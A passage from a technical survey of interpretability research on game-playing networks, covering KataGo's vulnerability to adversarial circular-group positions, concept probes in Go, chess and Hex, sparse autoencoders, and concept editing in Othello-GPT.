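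The results in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* make self-play a less convincing explanation. Its 19 by 19 networks learned from human games, without self-play. The convolutional network played 30 games from each of 24 positions containing circular groups and lost 70.4% of them to the adversary. A small network might lose some of these games because it is weak, but self-play doesn't seem to be necessary for the error.

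Adding attention to that network reduced its losses to 23.9%. The mean squared error in predicting who would own the circular groups fell from 2.58 to 1.07. Predictions range from −1 to 1, so a prediction at the wrong extreme has a squared error of 4. If every prediction were at one extreme or the other, those figures would mean the networks were wrong about roughly 65% of the groups without attention and 27% with it. Attention helped a lot in this test, but the adversary had not trained against either network.

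KataGo's own improvements have held up poorly against new adversaries. Since December 2022, its developers have started some self-play games from positions with circular groups, 0.08% of games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary, which had won 97% of its games at 4,096 visits, then won none of 400 against a retrained network using search. After further training, the adversary won 47% at 4,096 visits. The December 2023 network lost 65% of its games at 4,096 visits to a newer adversary, and the May 2024 network lost 56% at 65,536 visits to another.

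Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of training in which KataGo and an adversary took turns adapting to each other. Even with 65,536 visits, the final network lost 42% of its games to the final adversary. KataGo learned to handle the kinds of circular groups it had trained on but still misjudged variations that a human would find no harder. This is consistent with it having learned to recognise more shapes as dangerous, but not a general way to count their liberties or eyes. It may also be why Wu, in Scientific American, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases.

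## Reading human concepts with linear probes in Go, chess and Hex

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) seem to have come closest to probing for urgency. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, they trained linear probes on two Go networks to predict which Go terms a human reviewer would use when commenting on a position. The terms include sente, gote and tenuki. Du's ladder experiments and the work on circular groups don't test for urgency itself.

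The comments come from the Go Teaching Ladder, a volunteer service that ran from 1994 to 2016. Players submitted their games, and a reviewer with a higher rating commented on individual moves. Tomlin and colleagues used 9,524 games on 19 by 19 boards, with 458,182 comments that had a median length of 14 words. They took the 30 Go terms that reviewers used most and gave each position 30 yes-or-no labels, one for each term. They also wrote rules to detect four patterns on the board itself: cuts, eyes, ladders and walls. A wall, for example, is a row or column of at least four connected stones of one colour.

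They trained the first network to imitate the moves in 228,000 games, and it reached 1 kyu, just below the dan ranks, on a public Go server. The second was ELF OpenGo, the self-play program whose games Wu had used in his 2018 pooling tests. For every word and pattern, they fitted a separate logistic regression to each layer of each network and to the raw board.

### Scoring a probe for rare words

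Accuracy would be a misleading score here. Even the most common Go terms appear in only a little over 15,000 comments, about 3% of the total, so a probe that always predicted that a term was absent would be correct about 97% of the time.

Tomlin and colleagues used ROC AUC instead, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows how many of the true cases a probe catches, and how many of the others it flags by mistake, as its threshold for saying "yes" changes. The area under it has a simpler meaning. Take one random position whose comment contains the word and one whose comment doesn't, and call the probe's scores for them $s^+$ and $s^-$. Then

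$$\text{AUC}=P(s^+>s^-)+\tfrac12P(s^+=s^-).$$

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe for "tenuki" gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two positions with the word, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to three without it. It ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUC doesn't depend on how common a word is, so it can be compared across words. But a probe with a fairly good AUC can still be wrong nearly every time it flags a comment. With an AUC of 0.68, a probe might flag 61% of the comments that contain a word and 35% of those that don't. If 1% of comments contain the word, fewer than 2% of the flagged comments will contain it.

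These are some of the results, each from the layer where the probe did best:

| What the probe predicts | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Pincer" (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "Fuseki" (the opening) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| "Ko" | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "Atari" | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| "Gote" | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| "Tenuki" | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| "Sente" | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| "Force" | 0.58 | 0.58 |
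| All 30 words, average | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Four board patterns, average | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The scores for gote, tenuki and sente are better than chance and close to the average for all 30 words. But the probes were predicting what a reviewer would write rather than what is true of the position, so the scores are at most weak evidence that the networks represent something related to urgency.

### What a low score means

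Tomlin and colleagues had two kinds of label for cuts, eyes and walls: words and board patterns. Probes trained on the words scored from 0.64 to 0.74 for these concepts. Probes trained on the board patterns, which include the same three concepts, averaged 0.96 and 0.98. The networks were the same, so most of the difference probably comes from the labels.

"Atari" is an even clearer case, scoring only 0.69 although stones in atari should be easy to find from the input alone. Six of the imitation network's seven input grids sort the stones by colour and number of liberties.

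Reviewers often leave out what both players already know and mention things that never happened. In an example comment from the paper, a reviewer criticises a move's shape and says a more solid one would have left Black no sente moves. That position gets a positive label for sente because of moves Black might play later. "Force" is also a problem because it is an ordinary English word.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a probe reads a yes-or-no concept perfectly. Let $u$ be the share of positions with the concept among those whose comments use the word, and $v$ the share among the rest. The probe's AUC for the word is then

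$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(u-v).$$

Suppose tenuki is correct in 30% of positions, and reviewers use the word in 3% of those and 1% of the others. These invented rates give $u=56\%$ and $v=30\%$, so the perfect probe would score only 0.63. A score of 0.66 for "tenuki" is therefore compatible with a network that represents the concept very well, but also with one that doesn't represent it at all, if something else about the position predicts the word.

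High scores have a similar problem. Tomlin and colleagues found that Go terms were, as a group, significantly easier to predict than 60 control words, mostly everyday English. But one control word, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than nearly every Go term. The researchers suggest that this word tends to occur alongside certain Go concepts. "Fuseki" may score well partly because a probe can count the stones. Stone counting can't explain the results for Go terms in general, because a linear probe can already count stones on the raw board, and probes on later layers usually did better. Probes on the imitation network also did significantly better than probes on an untrained copy, so training made some of this information easier to read.

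Like AlphaGo Zero, ELF OpenGo receives several previous positions as input, while the imitation network receives only the current stones and information about ko. If the tenuki probe depended on the location of the last move, it should do much worse on the imitation network, but the scores for the two networks are 0.66 and 0.68. The probe may instead respond to positions where some area looks settled, which would be related to urgency, or simply to the stage of the game at which reviewers tend to use the word.

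### Probes with exact labels in chess

Labels computed from the position don't depend on what a reviewer chooses to mention. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used such labels to study a chess network with 20 residual blocks. They defined a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. Some of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores positions with hand-written formulas. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether the player to move is in check.

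After each block, the network has 64 squares with 256 channels each, or 16,384 activations. McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for every concept, at every block and at many points during training. For concepts with a numerical score, they chose $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_n\left(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_n+b-c_n\right)^2+\lambda\left(\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1+|b|\right),$$

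where $c_n$ is the value of the concept in position $n$. The second term penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. This keeps the probe from memorising its 100,000 training positions or working out a complicated concept for itself.

They then tested each probe on 30,000 other positions and calculated

$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum_n(c_n-\hat c_n)^2}{\sum_n(c_n-\bar c)^2},$$

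where $\hat c_n$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar c$ is the concept's average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0. An accuracy of 90% becomes 0.8.

Probing the network's input gives a baseline for what is readable before any computation, and probing the network before training gives one for what random weights make readable. McGrath and colleagues also trained probes to predict random numbers, and these scored zero everywhere.

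Many concepts were hard to read from the input or the untrained network. Their scores began to climb after about 32,000 of the million training steps, roughly when the network's opening moves were also changing quickly. A second training run produced a similar pattern. McGrath and colleagues report in the 2022 journal version that, in a trained network, the scores often rise with depth, then level off after about layer 10. The later layers may be selecting a move, or computing something that wasn't on the list of concepts.

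Linear probes could read some quite complicated concepts. From 64,000 training steps onwards, they predicted Stockfish's total evaluation of the position with an $r^2$ above 0.75 after 10 layers. Other concepts, many of them about pawns, scored close to zero in every layer.

### Threats in chess

Chess has no direct equivalent of tenuki, since the board doesn't divide into regions that a player can leave alone for a while. The chess concepts closest to urgency are about threats.

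One chess concept, has_mate_threat, is true when the opponent could checkmate in one move if the player to move passed. Chess players can't pass, but the definition uses the same imaginary pass as the cost of passing, $K$, in Go. McGrath and colleagues could predict this concept with high accuracy, and the score kept rising throughout the network instead of levelling off halfway.

has_mate_threat describes what happens after a pass, $V(\text{pass})$, but not how much better the best move is, so it still doesn't quite measure urgency. If the opponent threatens mate and no move can stop it, has_mate_threat is true even though $K$ is zero. It is also true when the player to move can give mate first and doesn't need to defend. The closest Go label would be whether a group dies if its owner ignores the last move, which is only half of the decision to play elsewhere.

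McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead, including at the opponent's possible moves. That is plausible, especially because long-distance captures become readable only after several layers, which fits a network that works out moves gradually. But the mate-threat probe alone doesn't rule out that the network recognises common mating patterns without considering any particular move.

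The results differ for Stockfish's general threat score, which combines many kinds of threat, such as an undefended piece or a pawn that can safely advance to attack something valuable, and subtracts the opponent's threats from the player's. In a well-trained network, probe accuracy for this score peaks in an early layer and then drops sharply. The journal version adds that the best probes for it first improved during training, then got worse as AlphaZero grew stronger.

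The drop across layers may occur because the network uses the information to compute something else and then discards it, or because it keeps the information in a nonlinear form. A generally low score could also mean that AlphaZero values threats differently from Stockfish. More specific concepts, such as whether a player can capture a queen, were much easier to read, so the network clearly has some information about threats but may not add them up as Stockfish does.

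Urgency in Go could easily behave the same way. It depends on factors such as a group's safety, its size and the value of moves elsewhere. If a probe for urgency failed in the last layer, the network might still have computed all of these factors in earlier layers. A failure could also mean the network evaluates the stones differently from the engine that produced the labels.

McGrath and colleagues looked at the test positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total evaluation was furthest off. In 12 of them the probe predicted a better score for White than Stockfish gave, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such a capture because its search will play it out anyway. AlphaZero's network seems to include it, although the labels did not. A probe for the score in Go might likewise pick up a group that is about to die, which would mix the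 value of the position with the urgency of the next move.

### How the penalty on weights can hide a concept

The penalty can lower the score for concepts that can occur anywhere on the board. McGrath and colleagues imagine a channel that is active on the square of a queen that the player can capture and zero everywhere else. To read it reliably, a probe needs a positive weight on every square where such a queen might stand. The penalty may leave weights only on the most common squares, and the score will then be below 1 even though the channel contains all the information.

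The problem would be worse for a channel that marks urgent points in Go, because the board has 361 points, compared with 64 squares in chess. Each point would be urgent in only a small fraction of the training positions, so the penalty could easily remove its weight. This is a reason not to treat a low score from a sparse probe as evidence that urgency is absent.

### Comparing probes with play in Hex

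*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a Hex-playing network could use the concepts in play, which neither of these studies did. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build a chain between their own two sides of the board. There are no captures. The program learned to play on a 9 by 9 board by AlphaZero's method, and its main network has eight layers of 512 neurons. Every neuron in the first layer receives the whole board, so distance isn't the obstacle that it is for convolutions.

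They chose nine concepts that people teach to Hex players. The simplest is the bridge, two stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other and the stones connect. A bridge is a bit like an area in Go that can wait, because its owner has to respond only if the opponent plays there.

For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards with and without the relevant pattern, adding random enemy stones. The boards without it contain the same numbers of stones, but with the pattern's stones moved at random, so a probe can't succeed by counting. They then compared each probe's accuracy with that of a probe trained on scrambled boards:

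$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real boards}-\text{accuracy on scrambled boards}.$$

The scrambling moves every cell to a new place, in the same way on every board. This keeps all the original information but separates neighbouring cells, so the patterns mean nothing in Hex. If a probe does equally well on the scrambled boards, we can infer little from its accuracy about what the network learned about Hex.

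The behavioural tests place the program in positions where it must use a concept to win. For the bridge, the opponent plays in one of the bridge's two cells and threatens to complete a winning chain. The program wins if it plays in the other cell and loses otherwise. Each concept is tested on 100 such boards.

Two of the concepts are about where not to play. A dead cell is an empty cell that can't affect the result, whichever player fills it. A captured cell already effectively belongs to one player, because that player can make it dead if the opponent moves there. The program passed the test for these concepts if it stayed out of the cell during a game against itself.

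### Where the probes and the tests disagreed

By the end of training, the program could use the other seven concepts to win, and the probes could detect them. But its play began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues think that the search found the right moves first, and that the network then picked up the concepts by learning to predict the search. The search started passing the tests before the policy network did, which fits this explanation.

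The timing is somewhat uncertain, though. They counted a 5% rise over the starting level as the first improvement for both the probes and the tests, but a rise of that size may be easier to detect in one than in the other. The network could also have stored some concepts in a nonlinear form before a linear probe could read them.

For the ladder concepts, the probes were accurate, but selectivity was low because probes on scrambled boards were accurate too. Hex ladders run along the edges, so there are fewer possible arrangements to learn. Low selectivity makes a probe's accuracy poor evidence that a network has a concept, but it doesn't show that the network lacks the concept, since the program still passed the ladder tests.

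For urgency, the most interesting disagreement between the probes and the program's play concerns dead and captured cells. Playing in one gains nothing, so in Go terms it is an area where a player should always tenuki. The probes could detect these concepts, though less well than most other concepts, yet at the end of training the program still played in such cells in 25% of the tests.

This could mean that the network contains the information but doesn't use it. A simpler explanation is that a wasted move often doesn't change the result. Training rewards the program for winning, however many moves it takes, so playing in a dead cell carries no penalty once the win is certain. In one such position, the program took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. A similar test in Go would have to use close positions with many points still undecided.

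Passing a behavioural test may not show that a program has learned the concept being tested, either. All seven concepts that help a player connect appear in positions where the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, so, as Lovering and colleagues acknowledge, the program could pass by learning to interrupt such chains regardless of the pattern. A set of Go positions in which every threat needs an answer would have the same weakness, because a network could pass by always replying locally.

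### Comparing the three studies

| | Go | Chess | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Words in comments, and rules for four patterns | Formulas applied to positions from human games | Patterns placed on generated boards |
| Main comparisons | Control words and an untrained network | Raw input, an untrained network and random labels | Scrambled boards |
| Most readable layers | Early for patterns, middle to late for words | Often level after layer 10 of 20, but threats peak early and mate threats keep rising | Middle for long-term concepts, final for short-term ones |
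| Link to the outputs | Not tested | Concepts used to predict the value output | Play in positions that require the concept |

Of the three types of label, the chess ones are probably the best model for urgency, because an engine can compute them for ordinary positions and they don't depend on what a reviewer chose to mention. The generated boards in Hex give more control but may look nothing like real games. Even when labels are exact, how researchers define them matters. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) recounts that a linear probe can recover the board state in Othello once researchers label each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent instead of as black or white.

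Comparing the results with probes on the raw input or an untrained network shows whether training made a concept easier to read. Scrambled boards show whether the probe could have learned the labels without the structure of the game. The control words in Go show only that Go vocabulary is more predictable than ordinary vocabulary. None of these baselines rules out the possibility that the probe is detecting a closely related concept that also depends on the game, such as atari instead of urgency.

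### Which layers to examine

The Go results fit fairly well with the idea that simple concepts appear early in a network and abstract ones late, though this order does not always hold. Tomlin and colleagues found that the board patterns were easiest to read in early layers. The words were usually easiest to read in the middle to late layers and, in ELF OpenGo, became harder to read in the last ones.

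In Hex, however, the same pattern can be most readable at different depths. Lovering and colleagues call a concept short-term if using it is enough to win, which usually means that the pattern already connects to the player's two sides. Short-term versions were most readable in the final layers and long-term versions in the middle ones. This also held in smaller networks with two and four layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest that recognising a short-term concept may require information from more of the board, and therefore more layers. Alternatively, concepts that determine the next move may end up closer to the output.

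The results were similar in chess, where being in check was most readable in later layers and the balance of material mostly in earlier ones. Stockfish's threats score fits this pattern less well, because it concerns immediate danger but was most readable in early layers.

These results could be compatible if a network first works out separate threats and later combines them to choose a move. A Go network would then represent the safety of a group in earlier layers and compare regions in later ones. Nobody has tested this guess, and the three networks differ in design, size and training. Still, the possibility makes probing a single layer risky. McGrath and colleagues warn against examining only the last layer, where some information the network used earlier may no longer be readable.

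### What the studies claim about cause

None of the three studies changed a concept inside a network to test the effect on its moves. Tomlin and colleagues make no claim about whether the networks use what the probes found. McGrath and colleagues say their probes measure correlation, not causation.

McGrath and colleagues used a simple formula to predict AlphaZero's value output from six Stockfish scores, including material, king safety and threats. Material began to matter after about 16,000 training steps, and threats, king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) from about 32,000. So AlphaZero's evaluation came to depend on something that varies with threats. But the formula uses Stockfish's scores rather than the network's activations, so it doesn't show that the evaluation relies on the information the probes detect.

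The Hex tests come closer to showing that the network uses the concepts, but they have a similar gap. Lovering and colleagues didn't check whether the program played badly on the same boards where a probe failed to find the concept. This check wouldn't have required editing the network, and a match between the two failures would have made a connection more likely, though it wouldn't have proved that one caused the other.

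Two later reviews, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), give the same warning about probes in general.

### KataGo and urgency

No probe for tenuki, sente or urgency in KataGo seems to have appeared on the preprint server arXiv in 2025 or 2026, although there may be work elsewhere. In the closest recent study, Chen and colleagues tested LoGos. They fine-tuned it on game records that Tomlin and colleagues collected, but labelled the moves with rules instead of relying on words in the comments.

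Chen and colleagues' results for ataris that the opponent should ignore are the most relevant to urgency. LoGos's win rates clearly favoured either the atari or the important move elsewhere in only 9% of the 500 positions, about 45 cases. It preferred the correct move, the one elsewhere, in 46.7% of those cases, roughly what guessing would give. It preferred the atari in 73.1% of the clear cases where it had labelled the move as atari, compared with 26.3% of those where it had not. Chen and colleagues examined only LoGos's answers, not its activations.

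## Finding a network's concepts without human labels

A probe is trained to detect only the concept its labels describe. If a Go network has learned its own version of urgency, a probe trained on a human definition might detect only part of it.

A probe trained on human labels could miss a distinction that a network makes, such as how hard a group is to capture. In a fight, the textbook count of a group's liberties is less useful than what Wu calls "fighting liberties", the number of realistic moves needed to capture the group. Suppose two black groups have three liberties each. White can capture the first group in three moves by filling its liberties one after another. Around the second group, Black would capture one of White's stones if White tried this straight away, so White must first protect that stone, and the capture takes four moves. Treating the two groups differently would help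 a network judge the fight, but a probe trained on the textbook count would label both as 3 and treat the difference in their activations as noise.

A network's version of urgency could also differ from players'. The network learns from search visits and game results, so its version might mix the points at stake with the chance of winning or the number of ko threats. Some researchers therefore extract concepts from the network and then work out what they mean. McGrath and colleagues did this alongside their probes, using a method that splits activations into a few non-negative parts. They found several parts in AlphaZero that people could interpret.

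### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector of activations $\mathbf h$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Training adjusts the dictionary to minimise the average of

$$\lVert\mathbf h-\hat{\mathbf h}\rVert_2+\lambda\sum_i f_i,\qquad \hat{\mathbf h}=\mathbf b+\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf d_i,$$

where $\mathbf d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i\ge 0$ is how active it is, and $\mathbf b$ is a constant vector. The first term rewards an accurate copy of the activations. The second penalises active features, so most of them are zero for any given position.

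It is hard to tell whether a dictionary of features is any good, because nobody has a list of the features a network uses. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, got around this with board games, where a program can check what is true of a position. They used two small language models that predict the next move from a written list of moves, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. They scored their autoencoders against about 1,000 known properties across the two games, most as simple as "there is a knight on f3".

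Their main score, coverage, uses the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the flagged positions have the property) and recall (how many of the positions with the property get flagged). For each property $g$ in the list $\mathcal G$, they looked for the single feature that detects it best:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}\max_{i,\,t}F_1\!\left(f_i>t\,f_i^{\max};\,g\right).$$

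Here $f_i^{\max}$ is the feature's highest activation and $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. For pieces on squares in chess, the best coverage was 0.48, compared with 0.98 for linear probes and 0.11 for an autoencoder trained on a network with random weights.

The features did much better when Karvonen and colleagues combined them. Rebuilding the board from every feature that indicated a piece on a square with at least 95% precision raised the chess score to 0.85. Many features respond to combinations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. Such a feature reliably indicates the pawn when it is active, but it misses most of the other positions with that pawn.

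The results for more strategic properties were mixed. These are F1 scores:

| Chess property | Linear probe | Best single feature | Best single feature, random weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| The player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| The player to move can capture a queen | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fork (one piece attacks two) | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
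| Pin (a piece can't move without exposing its king) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Squares the opponent threatens | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The second row shows how a search for urgency could fail. The probe shows that the information was there, but no single feature captured it much better than a feature from an untrained network. The untrained network's 0.52 may not reflect any detection of the property, because a feature that is always active gets an F1 score of $2p/(1+p)$ for a property that is true in a share $p$ of positions. If $p$ is 35%, that score is 0.52. If a local reply were correct in 60% of Go positions, an always-active feature would score 0.75 as a detector of urgent replies.

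The penalty on active features also encourages the autoencoder to merge concepts that often occur together. Suppose a network stores atari and urgency along two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Two separate features would add $1+1=2$ to the penalty, while one feature pointing halfway between them can reproduce the same activations and add only $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. If most of the urgent positions in the data contain an atari, the autoencoder may learn a feature for urgent ataris even though the network stores the two concepts separately. A dictionary full of narrow features would therefore be poor evidence that the network itself uses narrow pattern rules.

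The main weakness of Karvonen and colleagues' scores is that they depend on a list of properties that people wrote. An autoencoder scores well by rediscovering those properties, and a feature that matches none of them could be a new concept or junk. The models are also quite different from KataGo, and the Othello model was trained on random moves, so its training did not require it to learn strategy.

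A UCLA thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, suggests that features get harder to describe deeper in the network. It studied a model that predicts legal moves in Othello on a 6 by 6 board, and fitted a decision tree to each feature using hand-written facts about the game. In the first layer, the trees matched 35.8% of the autoencoder features almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99. In the last layer, they matched only 6.8% that well. For a related kind of dictionary, which replaces part of a layer's computation instead of copying its activations, the share fell from 58.1% to 1.8%.

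According to the thesis, the list of facts is mostly to blame for the unexplained features, because switching to a more powerful classifier did little to explain them. Interventions also confirmed that the features drive the model's predictions, so the ones that are hard to describe aren't just noise. If a Go network compares regions in its later layers, its features for urgency could be among the hardest to describe with a list of ordinary Go facts.

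### Interactions among stones

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, left the activations alone and tried to explain KataGo's value output in terms of the stones on the board. They converted White's estimated chance of winning into log-odds, $v=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, then removed stones in every possible combination and recorded how $v$ changed. The interaction among a set of stones $S$ is

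$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T),$$

where $v(T)$ is the output when only the stones in $T$ remain out of those under study. Suppose $v$ is 0 with neither of two stones, 0.5 with the first, 0.3 with the second and 2 with both. Their interaction is $2-0.5-0.3+0=1.2$, the part of White's advantage that requires both stones.

This formula describes an "and" relationship. Go also has "or" relationships. For example, if either of two stones would break a ladder, the second adds nothing once the first is there. Zhou and colleagues therefore split the output into one part made of "and" interactions and another made of "or" interactions, choosing the split that minimizes the total size of all the interactions.

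Ten stones already produce 1,024 reduced boards, so they studied only five white and five black stones per position and left the others in place. Fewer than 10% of the interactions had a sizeable effect, but this still left 100 to 250 for a single position. To get something that people could learn from, they picked out coalitions, small sets of stones that recur in many interactions, and gave each a share of the interactions that contain it:

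$$\varphi(T)=\sum_{S\supseteq T}\frac{|T|}{|S|}\left[I_{\text{and}}(S)+I_{\text{or}}(S)\right].$$

Professional players helped choose 50 coalitions and interpret some of the results, several of which made sense. The result closest to urgency came from a game in which adding a particular white stone to a coalition lowered the coalition's value to White. The players agreed that the stone wasted a move, given the shape White already had there.

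Other results puzzled the players. In the same game, two coalitions of three stones shared two stones, yet one scored +1.00 for White and the other −1.15. In an even game, the first score alone would raise White's chance of winning from 50% to about 73%, and the second alone would lower it to about 24%.

Such cases may reflect Go knowledge that people lack, but the method could also have produced them. Removing stones creates boards that KataGo would rarely or never see in training. Taking one stone out of a wall can kill the group behind it, so the reduced board may contain a different fight. Zhou and colleagues also found that the value output levels off when one side has many more stones than the other. This creates spurious interactions among large sets of stones, so they fitted a correction for it. A surprising attribution might come from that correction, or from the way they divided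 the output into "and" and "or" interactions. The players they consulted about which results made sense also co-wrote the paper, so those judgements weren't independent.

The method has a more basic limitation for studying urgency. It explains why the network rates a position as good for White, but not how much White would lose by playing elsewhere. It also can't locate a variable inside the network because it uses only the output.

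### Comparing continuations

Urgency is a difference between two continuations of the game, one in which the player answers locally and one in which she plays elsewhere. A search that considers both moves generates both continuations, so a researcher can compare the network's activations along them.

This also removes some of the shortcuts that can mislead a probe. Two continuations of equal length from the same position are at the same stage of the game and contain the same number of stones, unless someone captures or passes. The parts of the board that neither line touches are also identical, so the differences in activations mostly come from the moves themselves. An autoencoder given one position at a time lacks this comparison, so it may use much of its dictionary for details unrelated to the decision.

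Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used this approach to look for chess concepts in AlphaZero that grandmasters didn't already have. They took the line of play that the search preferred and several lines that it rejected, then looked for a vector $\mathbf v$ that separates them:

$$\min_{\mathbf v}\ \lVert\mathbf v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf v\cdot\mathbf h_t^+\ \ge\ \mathbf v\cdot\mathbf h_{t,j}^-\quad\text{for all } t\le T,\ j\le\tilde T.$$

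Here $\mathbf h_t^+$ holds the activations $t$ moves into the preferred line, and $\mathbf h_{t,j}^-$ holds those at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off after $j$ moves. Minimising the total size of the weights favours a vector that uses few activations. (A vector of zeros satisfies the inequalities as written, so the calculation also needs some way to exclude it.)

Under the inequality, the preferred line contains more of the concept. The inequality is reversed if the point of a plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece. The threatened corner in Go would be an example. The danger to the corner should be lower along the preferred line, where White saves it, than along the lines where White plays elsewhere and Black kills the group.

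Many vectors can satisfy these constraints, because a preferred line of ten moves gives only a few dozen inequalities, while each main layer of the network has thousands of activations. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered the candidates. They first tested whether each concept was teachable by training another network on positions that exemplify it and checking whether that network got better at similar positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. A second filter, for novelty, removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

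The novelty filter keeps a concept only if it contains information found in AlphaZero's own games but missing from human ones. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), reports that the researchers also used this comparison to choose which layers to search. They ran 17,184 positions through the network and estimated how many independent directions the activations covered. In layers 19 and 23, near the end of the network, AlphaZero's games covered more directions than grandmasters' games did. A researcher looking for urgency would have to drop this filter, because human games are full of urgent moves and the filter could discard the vector that represents urgency.

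One of the surviving concepts resembles tenuki in that it involves leaving the part of the board where the action seems to be, though it isn't a concept of urgency. In one position, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the board.

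The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions. Each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles. After studying AlphaZero's moves, they chose its move more often than before, with gains of 6 to 42 percentage points. The smallest gain amounts to at most three extra puzzles. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice, or from learning that the answer was usually a surprising move. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans, but such comments are weaker evidence than a comparison with players who had studied ordinary puzzles.

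If the method were used for urgency, a vector that only tracks who is winning could also satisfy every inequality, because the search prefers the lines it evaluates more highly. Including positions where the right move is to leave the corner would help separate danger from evaluation, since the preferred line there has the higher evaluation but leaves the corner in danger. This wouldn't rule out a vector that tracks where the last move was, at least early in each line, because answering the threat always means playing in the corner.

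Schut and colleagues also assume that each plan has one underlying concept and that the network stores it linearly. If a white move saves the corner while attacking a neighbouring group, the resulting vector would blend both purposes. If the network computes urgency by taking a maximum over the rest of the board, a single vector might capture urgency only roughly.

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, combined the comparison of lines with a sparse autoencoder, which can find many concepts at once. The autoencoder receives Lc0's activations for the starting position together with those for a later position, from either a better or a worse line. It divides its features into common ones, $\mathbf c$, and differentiating ones, $\mathbf d$, and training adds the penalty

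$$\lVert\mathbf c^+-\mathbf c^-\rVert_1+\lVert\mathbf d^+\odot\mathbf d^-\rVert_1,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists feature by feature. The first term pushes the common features to be equal in both lines. The second discourages a differentiating feature from being active in both: activations of 2 and 0 cost nothing, while 2 and 2 cost 4. For the threatened corner, the stones on the far side of the board should end up in $\mathbf c$, and whether the corner group survives should end up in $\mathbf d$.

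In practice the separation was weak. Poupart trained a linear probe to tell from the features whether a position came from a better or a worse line. Its F1 score was 0.566 with the differentiating features, 0.537 with the common ones and 0.578 with both. Guessing would score about 0.5 if the two kinds of line were equally frequent. (Poupart writes that the common features did better, which contradicts the paper's table.) Some features responded to only one line of play, like entries in a look-up table. Others seemed to represent the safety of pieces or a threat from a rook, but Poupart acknowledges cherry-picking these examples.

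The labels may be part of the problem. Poupart chose the better lines from the network's immediate outputs, without a full search. In test matches, most versions of this selection rule played worse than the raw policy, so many of the lines labeled as better may not have been. Schut and colleagues took their lines from AlphaZero's search statistics, and training a contrastive autoencoder on lines like those would be a fairer test of whether the idea can work for urgency.

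## Whether editing internal concepts changes play in Othello, chess and Sokoban

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. A new disc flips every line of enemy discs that it traps against another disc of its own colour, and the player with more discs at the end wins. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves from games of random legal moves. The model never received the board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy, which is hard to do without tracking the discs.

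Linear probes for the colour of the disc on each square did poorly, but nonlinear ones worked. Li and colleagues used the nonlinear probes to edit the model's representation of the board. They changed the activations so that a probe's output for a chosen square changed to a different disc, then let the model finish its calculation. Its predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The input moves hadn't changed, so the shift must have come from the edited activations.

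### Black and white, or mine and theirs

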